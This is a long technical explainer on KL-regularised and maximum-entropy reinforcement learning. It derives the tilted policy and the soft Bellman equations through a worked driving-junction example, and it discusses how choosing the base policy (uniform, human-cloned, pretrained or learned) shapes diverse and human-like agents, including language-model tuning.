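# Maximum-entropy and KL-regularised learning of diverse and human-like policies

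## What the method does and the concepts it uses

KL-regularised reinforcement learning trains an agent to do a task well while keeping its behaviour close to a fixed pattern that the designer chose. If the pattern is to pick every available action with equal probability, the method is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and it tends to produce varied behaviour. The pattern can also be a model of how people act, in which case the aim is an agent that performs well and still behaves in ways people recognise. Researchers have used the method in robotics, planning, board games, the negotiation game Diplomacy, simulated driving and the training of language models.

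### A driver at a junction

A driver at a busy junction can wait for a gap, edge forward, or cut in ahead of an oncoming car. A policy is a rule that gives each of these actions a probability in each situation the driver may meet. A reward is a number that scores what happens, for instance +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, defines the standard problem of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The total covers the whole trip because each action affects the situations that follow.

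Reward alone favours cutting in if that gets the car through soonest without a crash, whatever the other drivers expect. The problem is worse when the agent learns by self-play, against or alongside copies of itself. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains that self-play is appealing because the partner improves as the agent does, so practice gets harder without anyone designing harder exercises. In a game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a reward for winning is enough to produce strong play against any opponent. But drivers also have to share conventions, and a population of copies can settle on conventions of its own. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. A designer can add reward terms to prevent this, but the work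 is slow. GIGAFLOW, an earlier driving system built this way, needed nine individually tuned reward terms.

An alternative is to copy people through behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the actions in recorded demonstrations. A cloned driver would then wait, edge and cut in about as often as the recorded drivers did. But Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that in several games that demand long planning, policies cloned from experts play much worse than those experts. In driving, small errors also accumulate, because a clone that drifts slightly off the usual line reaches situations where it has few recorded actions to copy.

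Jacob and colleagues give the example of a four-way stop, where a self-driving car should follow the existing human convention rather than the solution it found in self-play. Neither reward nor imitation is sufficient there, because the car needs to drive competently and in roughly the way other drivers expect.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory measure how varied a policy is and how close it is to human behaviour. Suppose recordings of the junction show people waiting 70% of the time, edging forward 25% and cutting in 5%.

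Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed, and is measured in nats. The human drivers' entropy is 0.75 nats. A policy that always waits has an entropy of zero, and one that picks each manoeuvre a third of the time has 1.10 nats, the maximum for three options. Entropy does not measure quality. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that low entropy in a language model means its continuations are predictable under the model, but they may still be wrong.

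Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, and is zero when the two agree. A policy's divergence from the base is the average, over actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the base's, with each action weighted by how often the policy takes it. People cut in one time in twenty, so a policy that always cuts in has a divergence from them of the logarithm of 20, or 3.00 nats. A policy that always waits has a divergence of only 0.36 nats.

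| Policy (wait / edge / cut in) | Entropy | Divergence of policy from people | Divergence of people from policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people (70 / 25 / 5) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Always waits (100 / 0 / 0) | 0 | 0.36 | infinite |
| Even spread (33 / 33 / 33) | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Always cuts in (0 / 0 / 100) | 0 | 3.00 | infinite |

The last two columns differ because KL divergence is not symmetric. It also fails the triangle inequality, so it is not strictly a distance. The infinities arise from differences in support, the set of actions to which a distribution gives more than zero probability. People sometimes edge forward and the always-waiting policy never does, so the divergence is infinite when averaged over people's actions. Averaging over the policy's actions instead leaves edging forward out of the calculation.

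Most of the methods penalise the divergence of the policy from the base, shown in the third column of the table, but Cornelisse and colleagues penalise the divergence in the fourth. Papers don't use the labels "forward KL" and "reverse KL" consistently. For example, "forward KL" in *Probe with Participation Trophies* means the same direction as "reverse KL" in *ARMOR* (2026), a study of language-model training.

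### The objective

The agent maximises its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of its policy from a base policy. The base policy is a fixed distribution over behaviours, also called the reference, prior, default or anchor policy. It is called a human anchor when it is learned by imitating recorded human behaviour. The weight β, written λ in the papers on games, sets how heavily the agent is penalised for diverging from the base policy.

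Suppose that at the junction waiting earns a reward of 1, edging forward earns 1.2 and cutting in earns 1.5, and that the base is the human distribution. A policy that copies the human drivers earns 1.08 on average and incurs no penalty. A policy that always cuts in earns 1.5 but has a penalty of 3.00 times β. When β is 0.1, this leaves it with 1.20, more than the copy's 1.08. When β is 0.5, the penalty cancels the whole reward. In both cases, a blend that starts from the human frequencies and raises the probability of the more rewarding manoeuvres does better than either policy.

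If a uniform base replaces the human anchor, the penalty becomes a bonus for entropy. This is because the divergence of a policy from a uniform distribution equals the maximum possible entropy minus the policy's own entropy. The resulting method is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Levine adds that over a whole trip, rather than at a single junction, the objective also favours reaching situations that leave the policy several options. A simple bonus for randomness at each step does not do this.

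### Where the idea came from

The method's use of entropy comes from statistical physics. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that, among all the distributions that fit the known facts, we should adopt the one with the highest entropy, because any other would assume information that nobody has. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied this rule to human behaviour. It used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to infer what the drivers valued in a route. Many distributions over routes fitted the records equally well. Jaynes's rule selects the one in which routes with equal reward are equally likely and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

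The penalty for departing from a base policy came from control theory and was not originally meant for imitating people. Todorov's 2006 paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* describes a system that moves randomly between states and a controller that can change the probability of each move. To do so, the controller sets a penalty for every possible next state before each step, then incurs the penalty for the state that occurs. The expected penalty equals the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities. This makes the equation for the best plan linear, and so much easier to solve. The controller cannot produce a move that the uncontrolled system never makes.

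Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, named this class of problems KL control. Their solution avoids costly states while departing as little as possible from the system's free behaviour. One of their examples shows how this can preserve variety. A tower of four blocks has to move to the opposite side of a ring of four positions, one block at a time, and the free behaviour consists of random moves. Going left is as good as going right, and the solution gives the two directions equal probability for the first block. A planner whose only objective was to reach the goal could always use the same direction.

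### How language models are trained

A language model is also a policy, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a large body of text, which amounts to behavioural cloning of the people who wrote it. Developers then usually tune the model on examples of the kind of answer they want, and keep a frozen copy of the result as the base policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this approach for summaries of Reddit posts. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which of the two a labeller would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's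 probability for the summary and the frozen copy's. The average of that logarithm over the new model's summaries is the KL divergence.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It works as an entropy bonus that discourages the policy from collapsing to a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises the second reason, because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The base therefore has a somewhat different role here than at the junction. Jacob and colleagues regard closeness to the human anchor as desirable in itself, whereas in language-model tuning it is largely a safeguard against an unreliable reward. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the motivation for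 the penalty was "not widely understood" even though the recipe was already immensely popular.

Much recent training uses problems with checkable answers, where a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This setting has no reward model to exploit, and papers differ on whether the KL penalty helps. The French company Mistral expected its reasoning model to move a long way from its starting point, and *Magistral* (2025) reports that the penalty "primarily hinders training". *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports experiments in which the model producing the answers lagged several updates behind the model in training. Two ways of applying the penalty kept those runs stable. Two other ways of applying it, and using no penalty at all, led to unstable runs.

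### Diversity and human-likeness

One penalty does not necessarily produce both varied and human-like behaviour, because a policy can be closer to human behaviour than another while being less varied. At the junction, the policy that always waits has no variety, yet by the measure that most methods penalise it is closer to people (0.36 nats) than the even spread (0.48 nats), which has the most variety possible.

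Language models give a starker example of varied output that is not human-like. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) includes samples from models tuned to write positive text, with no penalty for diverging from the pretrained model. One model repeated "easily easily easily". Another, trained with an entropy bonus, wrote strings of adverbs and word fragments in no grammatical order. The bonus rewarded unpredictable text, and most unpredictable sequences of tokens are not English. Both models scored highly on the automatic measure of sentiment.

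An entropy bonus may not even produce the intended variety. Magistral reports that, with the same bonus, entropy fell during training on mathematics problems but rose too much during training on a mixture of mathematics and code.

The opposite failure, human-like behaviour without variety, is a form of mode collapse in which the policy concentrates on one or a few of several equally good behaviours. Reward alone does not prevent this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its answers over every correct possibility. The penalty does favour the spread, but sometimes only weakly. *ARMOR* explains that the usual form of the penalty punishes outputs that are unlikely under the base, but adds no separate penalty for valid outputs that the policy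 has stopped producing. This is also why the always-waiting driver receives only a small penalty.

The most common test of human-likeness, top-1 accuracy, cannot detect this second failure. It measures how often a model's most probable action is the one the person took. At the junction, a model that always waits scores 70%, and so does a model that reproduces the human frequencies exactly, because both rank waiting first. To check whether an agent still edges forward a quarter of the time, a tester has to compare its whole action distribution with the human one.

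## The objective and the policy that maximises it

The best compromise between reward and closeness to the base policy is called the tilted policy. Its exact formula multiplies the base policy's probability of each action by exp(reward/β), then rescales the products so that they sum to one. For a single decision, the formula can be derived in a few lines of calculus, and a recursion extends it to sequences of decisions.

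### The solution for a single decision

Write π(a) for the probability that the agent gives to action a, π₀(a) for the base policy's probability, and r(a) for the reward. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

where both sums run over all the actions. The left-hand sum is the expected reward, and the right-hand one is the KL divergence of the policy from the base. The agent may choose any probabilities that sum to one.

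A Lagrange multiplier handles that constraint. The method adds a term μ(Σ π(a) − 1) to the objective, where μ is an unknown number, and looks for the point at which every derivative is zero. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), a study of language-model training, sets out the steps. Differentiating with respect to π(a) gives one equation for each action:

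r(a) − β ( log( π(a) / π₀(a) ) + 1 ) + μ = 0

Rearranging gives

log π(a) = log π₀(a) + r(a)/β + (μ/β − 1)

The last bracket is the same for every action, so its only effect is to rescale the probabilities. Taking exponentials and choosing the scale that makes them sum to one gives the tilted policy:

π⋆(a) = π₀(a) exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp( r(a)/β )

*Advantage Matching* (2026) explains that this is the only solution because the KL term makes the objective strictly concave, so it has a single peak. As in Todorov's control problem, the agent never takes an action that the base rules out. It keeps some probability on every action that the base allows, however low the reward, as long as the reward is finite.

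We can apply the formula to the junction with simpler rewards than before: 0 for waiting, 0.5 for edging forward and 1 for cutting in. The base is still the human distribution, and β is 0.25.

| Manoeuvre | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Human base | Base × exponential | Tilted policy, human base | Tilted policy, uniform base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
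| Edge forward | 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Cut in | 1 | 54.60 | 0.05 | 2.73 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

With the human base, Z is 5.28, the sum of the fifth column. The tilted policy's average reward is 0.69 and its KL divergence from the human base is 1.11 nats, so it scores 0.42 on the combined objective, compared with 0.18 for copying people and 0.25 for always cutting in.

The score of 0.42 equals β log Z because each of the three manoeuvres comes to that amount when its share of the penalty, β log(π⋆(a)/π₀(a)), is subtracted from its reward. Cutting in earns 1 but loses 0.58, because the policy does it ten times as often as people do. Waiting earns nothing but gains 0.42, because the policy does it less often than people do. Since all three values are equal, the agent has nothing to gain by moving probability from one manoeuvre to another.

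The tilted policy maximises this objective, but that doesn't make it a good imitation of a human driver. It cuts in on more than half of its approaches, while people do so on one in twenty. A larger β would bring its behaviour closer to theirs.

### A uniform base and the entropy bonus

With a uniform base over k actions, the KL penalty turns into the entropy bonus described earlier. Writing H(π) for the policy's entropy, the objective is

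J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) + β H(π) − β log k

For a single decision, the last term is a constant and does not affect which policy is best. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives both this case and the general one, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered the tilted policy independently of earlier work in control. Physicists call the same form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

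In the last column of the table, the policy with the uniform base has an entropy of 0.44 nats, less than half the 0.98 nats that the human anchor produces at the same β. The human anchor produces more entropy because people favour waiting while the reward favours cutting in, so the two influences partly cancel. With a uniform base, only the entropy bonus opposes the reward. An entropy bonus guarantees the best trade-off between reward and entropy, but a different base can still produce a more varied policy.

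The KL penalty with a human anchor π₀ is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π₀(a) for each action, because the logarithm of π(a)/π₀(a) is log π(a) minus log π₀(a). At the junction, this extra term deducts 0.75 from the reward for cutting in, 0.35 from edging forward and 0.09 from waiting. Levine uses this equivalence to justify deriving the theory only for a uniform base.

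### Sequences of decisions

On a whole trip the agent maximises the expected total, over all steps, of the reward minus β times the KL divergence at that step. Let s be the current situation and s′ the next one. The solution comes from working backwards. The last decision is a single decision, so the tilted policy solves it, and the best achievable score there is β log Z. One step earlier, the agent can add the expected value of that score to the immediate reward of each action. It then faces a single decision again, with these totals in place of the rewards. Repeating the argument back to the start gives the soft Bellman equations:

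Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′) over the possible next situations

V(s) = β log Σ π₀(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/β )

π⋆(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )/β )

V(s) is the highest total reward, minus penalties, that the agent can expect from situation s onwards. Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first, leaving out the penalty for the current choice. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) gives the equations in this form, but also discounts later rewards. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) proves that the logarithm in the middle equation equals the maximum of expected Q minus β times the divergence from the base. The backward argument relies on this equality.

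The ordinary Bellman equation sets V(s) to the highest Q among the available actions. The soft version sets it between that maximum and the average Q under the base policy. At the junction, the soft value is 0.42, between the human average of 0.18 and the maximum of 1. As β approaches zero, the soft value approaches the highest Q among the actions that the base policy sometimes takes.

Many papers omit π₀ from the middle equation because they assume a uniform base and an entropy bonus. One of them, *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017), proves that applying the equations repeatedly to a rough first estimate converges to the right values. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the sum becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute, so Haarnoja and colleagues estimated it from samples and trained a second network to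 draw actions from the resulting distribution.

The recursion also works with bases that are neither uniform nor human. In *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots with a base that comes from a planner. The planner tries many action sequences in a learned model of the world, and the KL penalty keeps the robot's policy near the planner's choices.

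When an action fully determines the next situation, the step-by-step solution is the same as tilting whole sequences, which means multiplying the base's probability for each sequence by exp(total reward/β) and rescaling. The two agree because, when the policy's probabilities are multiplied along a sequence, the V at each step cancels against the V from the step before. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) gives the proof. Language models meet the condition, since adding a token to a text has only one possible result. The ideal policy is therefore the same whether a summary is treated as one large decision or as a few hundred small ones.

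*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that if the reward arrives only at the end of a text, the soft value of an unfinished text depends only on how the base model would complete it. This value is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's completions. When β is small, high-reward completions dominate the average, so an unpromising opening can still have a high value if the base model occasionally completes it well.

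### Penalties now and penalties later

A one-step penalty or entropy bonus leaves future penalties and bonuses out of account, and this changes where the agent chooses to go.

Suppose the driver first has to pick between two streets, which people pick equally often. One leads to the junction, and the other leads to a traffic light where every driver behaves the same way and earns 0.5. The average reward at the junction is 0.69, but earning it requires driving differently from other people, and the penalty for this lowers the junction's soft value to 0.42. An agent that counts future penalties compares 0.42 with 0.5 and takes the junction street 42% of the time, while one that ignores them compares 0.69 with 0.5 and takes it 68% of the time. Schulman and colleagues describe the penalty as one for "mental effort", and point out that the one-step version neglects the effort that the current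 action will require later.

The same thing happens with entropy. Suppose one road leads straight home and another leads to a fork with three ways home, and all four routes earn the same reward. An agent with a one-step bonus values the two roads equally, so it takes each half the time. An agent that maximises entropy over the whole trip takes the road with the fork 75% of the time, which makes all four routes equally likely. Haarnoja and colleagues stress this distinction because they want their method to learn every good way of doing a task.

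It is less clear how much the distinction matters in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared the two versions on Atari games, using settings they had tuned for the one-step bonus, and counting future entropy did as well or possibly better. This is weak evidence for the fuller objective, and the comparison measured only score, not variety. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) observes that most work on entropy regularisation does not separate the effects of the two versions. Serra-Gomez and colleagues found that the paper on TD-MPC2, an earlier robot-learning system, reports an algorithm that counts future entropy, but the system's public code leaves entropy out of the value estimates.

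The term β log k does not affect the best policy for a single decision, but in a sequence it appears at every step. It can then change the best policy if the number of steps or available actions depends on what the agent does. At the fork, for example, an agent with a KL penalty and a base policy that picks uniformly at each turning would go back to taking each road half the time.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) gives an example that makes the effect of trip length easy to calculate. An agent can finish at once for a reward of 1, or dither for a reward of 0 and possibly face the same choice again. Suppose dithering brings the choice back 90% of the time and β is 1. Under the soft Bellman equation, an agent with an entropy bonus dithers 78% of the time, because every return to the choice brings another bonus. With a KL penalty from a uniform base, it dithers 46% of the time.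 Schulman and colleagues saw a similar effect in another Atari test. The entropy bonus did slightly better than the standard algorithm and the KL penalty did worse, so they suspected that the benefit came from the added constant, which encourages longer games. They ran each version only twice per game.

### The same objective as a distance from the tilted policy

The tilted policy also provides a different way to write the objective. Take the KL divergence of any policy π from π⋆, and substitute the formula for π⋆:

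KL(π ‖ π⋆) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/β) Σ π(a) r(a) + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π⋆)

Z does not depend on π, so maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the tilted policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, which proves the solution again without calculus. Dymetman derives a family of related results from this property alone.

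The identity shows how far any policy's score falls short of the best. At the junction, the policy that copies people has a divergence of 0.96 nats from the tilted policy. Multiplying this by β gives 0.24, the gap between the copy's score of 0.18 and the best score of 0.42. The identity also implies that if a neural network cannot represent the tilted policy exactly, ideal training would find the closest policy it can represent, with closeness averaged over that policy's own actions. Minimising the reverse divergence would give a different policy.

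Solving the formula for the reward gives r(a) = β log(π⋆(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z, so any policy with the same support as the base is the ideal policy for some reward. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues used this relationship to develop direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model.

The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If an agent departs far from human habits, we therefore cannot tell from the policy alone whether the reward was strong or the penalty was weak.

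### The Bayesian reading

The tilted policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley) interprets the tilted policy as a posterior. The prior is the base language model's distribution over texts, and the evidence is an imagined observation that the text is "optimal", with likelihood exp(reward/β).

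In the junction example, we first subtract 1 from every reward, because a likelihood cannot exceed 1. This leaves the tilted policy unchanged. The likelihoods for waiting, edging and cutting in are then 0.018, 0.135 and 1. Multiplying them by the human frequencies gives 0.013, 0.034 and 0.050, and dividing by their sum, 0.097, gives 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52 as before. These are the probabilities we should assign to the three manoeuvres if we learned only that a human driver's manoeuvre had been "optimal" in this sense.

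Training the policy to maximise the objective J approximates the posterior. J divided by β is a lower bound on the logarithm of the total probability of the evidence, and the two are equal when the policy equals the posterior. Statisticians call this method variational inference. Other inference methods need no training. For example, an agent could draw a manoeuvre from the human base, keep it with a probability equal to its likelihood, and otherwise draw again. It would keep about one draw in ten, and these would follow the tilted policy exactly.

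Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit as separating the choice of target distribution from the problem of reaching it. A model can behave badly because the designer specified the wrong posterior or because training approximated the right one poorly, and the remedies differ. The target also need not involve an exponential. If the only requirement is that a chatbot never swears, the posterior can be the base model's distribution with every text containing a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

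They go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for tuning language models at all. They argue that reward maximisation without the KL term makes models degenerate, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well as the usual method. They conclude that the good results come from the divergence. This is a reasonable argument about which methods to develop next, but it doesn't establish whether KL-regularised training itself should be described as reward maximisation or divergence minimisation, because the two descriptions have identical solutions and differ only by a constant.

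Proponents of the Bayesian account acknowledge that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β, and that it did not explain why reward in training runs tends to rise with the square root of the divergence from the base. Bayes' rule guarantees that the update is correct given the likelihood, but it gives no reason to believe that exp(reward/β) is the right likelihood. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, point out that in physics the exponential form follows from known averages, such as a gas's mean energy. In reinforcement learning, nobody has observed an average reward that the agent's behaviour must match. The designer chooses the reward, and maximum entropy is a postulate of the method.

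### Why naive inference is too optimistic

In control as inference, we assume that every step of a trip was observed to be "optimal" and infer which actions were probably taken. The result agrees with the soft Bellman equations if the environment has no randomness. Driving and most games do involve chance, so the inference needs a correction, because conditioning on success changes the agent's beliefs about how chance events will turn out as well as its choice of actions.

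Suppose the driver can wait, for a guaranteed reward of 0.5, or cut in ahead of a car that brakes half the time. Cutting in earns the driver 1 if the other car brakes and −1 if it doesn't and they collide. The base gives both options equal probability, and β is again 0.25. Cutting in has an average reward of zero, and the tilted policy chooses it 12% of the time.

Naive inference exponentiates the reward of each possible outcome before averaging. The good outcome contributes exp(4), or 54.6, and the collision contributes exp(−4), or 0.02. The average is 27.3, compared with 7.4 for waiting, so the agent cuts in 79% of the time. Making the collision ten times worse barely changes this figure, because the collision's contribution is already close to zero. Tolpin uses a similar one-step example to distinguish this kind of inference, which averages the exponential of the reward, from entropy-regularised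 learning, which takes the exponential of the average reward.

Levine traces the error to the posterior's version of the environment. Given a cut-in and a report of success, the posterior probability that the other car braked is 99.97%, and the agent plans as if it could count on that. In effect it believes that it has some control over other people's brakes. For longer trips the mistake enters the recursion as

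Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log( the average of exp( V(s′)/β ) )

where a single very good outcome can dominate the average even if a disaster is just as likely. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls this optimistic inference. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) describes the same problem in models that learn to act by predicting what happened before a good outcome, since some of those outcomes were luck.

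The correction is to hold the dynamics fixed. The agent looks for the trajectory distribution closest to the posterior, but only among distributions that combine some policy with the environment's true probabilities. The other car must then brake half the time, regardless of the agent's preference. Blumenthal and colleagues show that the true probabilities appear in both distributions, so they cancel in the logarithm of the ratio. Only the rewards and the agent's divergence from the base remain, which is the original objective. The recursion again uses the plain average of V(s′), and the probability of cutting in falls to 12%.

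In a random environment, the tilted distribution over whole trips may be unachievable, because no policy can make the other driver brake 99.97% of the time. The best policy then yields only the closest achievable distribution. The formula for π⋆ still holds exactly at each decision, provided that Q replaces the immediate reward.

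## What serves as the base policy and what it counts as typical

The tilted policy can start from any base, but the choice of base determines which behaviour avoids the penalty. Researchers mainly use four kinds.

| Base policy | Where its probabilities come from | What it counts as typical | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The list of available actions | A random choice from the list | Changes when the designer rewrites the list |
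| Cloned from people | Recorded human actions | Whatever people did often in the recordings | Unreliable in situations the recordings lack |
| Pretrained generative model | A large body of text or recorded behaviour | Whatever resembles that material | The material may come from mixed or non-human sources |
| Learned default | The agent's own behaviour during training | The agent's habits across many tasks | Has no necessary connection with people |

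The kinds overlap. A pretrained language model, for instance, is also a clone of people.

### Uniform bases depend on how actions are described

A uniform base gives equal probability to every action on a list the designer chose, so it is neutral only relative to that list.

Suppose, as before, that waiting at the junction earns 0, edging forward earns 0.5 and cutting in earns 1, with β at 0.25. If the designer replaces "edge forward" with five actions, for edging forward at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 km/h, and each still earns 0.5, the policy changes even though the road and the rewards are the same.

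| Manoeuvre | Uniform base, three entries | Uniform base, seven entries | Human base, either list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Edge forward (all speeds) | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cut in | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Each new entry has the same weight as the original, so together the five have five times the weight. Splitting an action into n equivalent entries has the same effect as adding β log n to its reward. Here that is 0.40, so the agent acts as if edging forward earned 0.90. The human base avoids the problem because the five speeds split people's 25% between them, so the total stays the same.

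Entropy is just as sensitive to the list of actions. The policy's entropy rises from 0.44 to 1.37 nats, and 0.64 of the 1.37 nats come from the choice among five speeds that other drivers could hardly tell apart. With continuous actions, the choice of units causes the same problem. A base that is uniform over steering angles is not uniform over turning radii, because equal changes in angle produce unequal changes in radius.

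*Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) shows that this matters in practice, with an experiment on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person video-game tasks such as finding a way through a maze. Researchers usually give agents a short, hand-picked list of actions for these tasks. The list has more ways to move forward than backward, so even an agent that picks at random gets away from its starting point. When Galashov and colleagues replaced it with a full list of 648 combinations of movements, an agent with a uniform base did worse than agents that learned a base during training.

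The simplest learned base was a single distribution that reflected how often the agent took each action and did not depend on the situation. It gave moving forward a probability of about 70% and moving backward about 10%, and it performed surprisingly well. Learning a base did not improve performance with the hand-picked list, so the learned base had apparently recovered some of the knowledge that designers had put into that list.

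### Bases cloned from people

A human anchor reflects how often people took each action, but frequent behaviour need not be good or acceptable. Suppose 80% of the recorded drivers on some road exceed the speed limit. The divergence from this anchor is 0.22 nats for a policy that always speeds and 1.61 nats for one that always obeys the limit, so obeying the limit is penalised about seven times as heavily. Behaviour that people expect of each other can also be rare in the data. Drivers expect one another to make way for an ambulance, but a few hours of recordings may not include one.

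A human anchor also merges the behaviour of different people. The junction frequencies of 70%, 25% and 5% could come from drivers who each mix the three manoeuvres, or from a population in which 70% of drivers always wait, 25% always edge forward and 5% always cut in. If the recordings don't identify the drivers, the anchor is the same in both cases. In the second case, an agent that reproduced the anchor exactly would be timid at one junction and aggressive at the next, although no recorded driver behaved that way.

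The recording method can also leave traces in the data. Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, showed evaluators video clips of a simulated robot hand. In some clips people controlled the hand remotely, and in the others a trained agent did. One evaluator judged a human clip to be non-human because the hand overshot its target and corrected itself twice before settling. The researchers attribute these movements to the remote operation. A policy cloned from such recordings would treat the overshooting as typical human movement.

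The anchor is least informative where the recordings are sparse. Suppose they include only three approaches to the junction in snow, and that people edge forward on a quarter of such approaches. The chance that none of the three shows it is 42%. In that case, an anchor built from simple counts would give edging forward a probability of zero, and the tilted policy could never do it. A neural network avoids exact zeros by generalising from other situations, but the recordings barely constrain its predictions there. The amount of human data an anchor needs varies by task, and Cornelisse and colleagues' driving agents use only a little.

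### Overconfident anchors

For continuous actions such as steering, a clone usually predicts a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The mean is the most likely action, and the variance should be large when the clone has little basis for a prediction. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that a neural network's predicted variance often falls almost to zero away from the demonstrations. The usual training method maximises the probability of the recorded actions, which does nothing to keep the variance high in situations that nobody recorded.

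This makes the penalty explode. If the agent's policy is also a Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ², its divergence from the anchor is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = log(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

If the agent's mean differs from the anchor's by 0.1 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If the anchor's standard deviation shrinks to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the divergence rises to 97 nats.

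Rudner and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to the gradient, the signal that tells the training algorithm how to adjust the policy. The gradient includes the slope of the anchor's log-probability:

∇ₐ log π₀(a) = −(a − μ₀)/σ₀²

For an action at a fixed distance from the anchor's mean, this term is proportional to 1/σ₀², so it grows a hundredfold in the example. According to the proposition, the size of the policy's whole gradient tends to infinity as σ₀² tends to zero, provided that changing the policy's parameters changes its actions. Training therefore pulls the policy hardest towards the anchor's mean where that mean may be a poor guess.

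One experiment tested the effect of variance alone by training simulated walking robots with an anchor whose mean was fixed and whose variance was set to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. The fixed mean achieves 60% of the best possible performance. With smaller variances, the penalties and gradients grew, training became unstable, and the robots' returns fell or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

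Several simple repairs failed or helped only a little:

- **A minimum variance** keeps the penalty finite. But the variance still doesn't rise away from the data, so the anchor continues to pull the agent towards bad guesses.
- **An entropy bonus while training the clone** reduced the collapse, but variance remained higher near the demonstrations than away from them.
- **An ensemble of several networks** prevented the collapse in some regions and not in others.
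- **A Laplace distribution**, which gives extreme actions more probability than a Gaussian does, makes the gradient grow with 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀². Agents with this anchor still learned nothing useful in two tasks with a simulated hand.

The remedy that worked was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an action from the similarity between the current situation and the recorded ones. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and grows with distance from them. The agent therefore stays close to the expert in familiar situations and has more freedom to explore elsewhere. When the simulated hand had to open a door, the agent reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 steps of practice. AWAC, the best earlier method, needed four times as many.

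Another test on the door task used the same mean for every anchor and changed only the variance. Following that mean alone succeeds about 80% of the time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. With the Gaussian process's variance, they succeeded nearly every time. An overconfident anchor can therefore leave an agent performing much worse than if it had simply taken the anchor's mean action.

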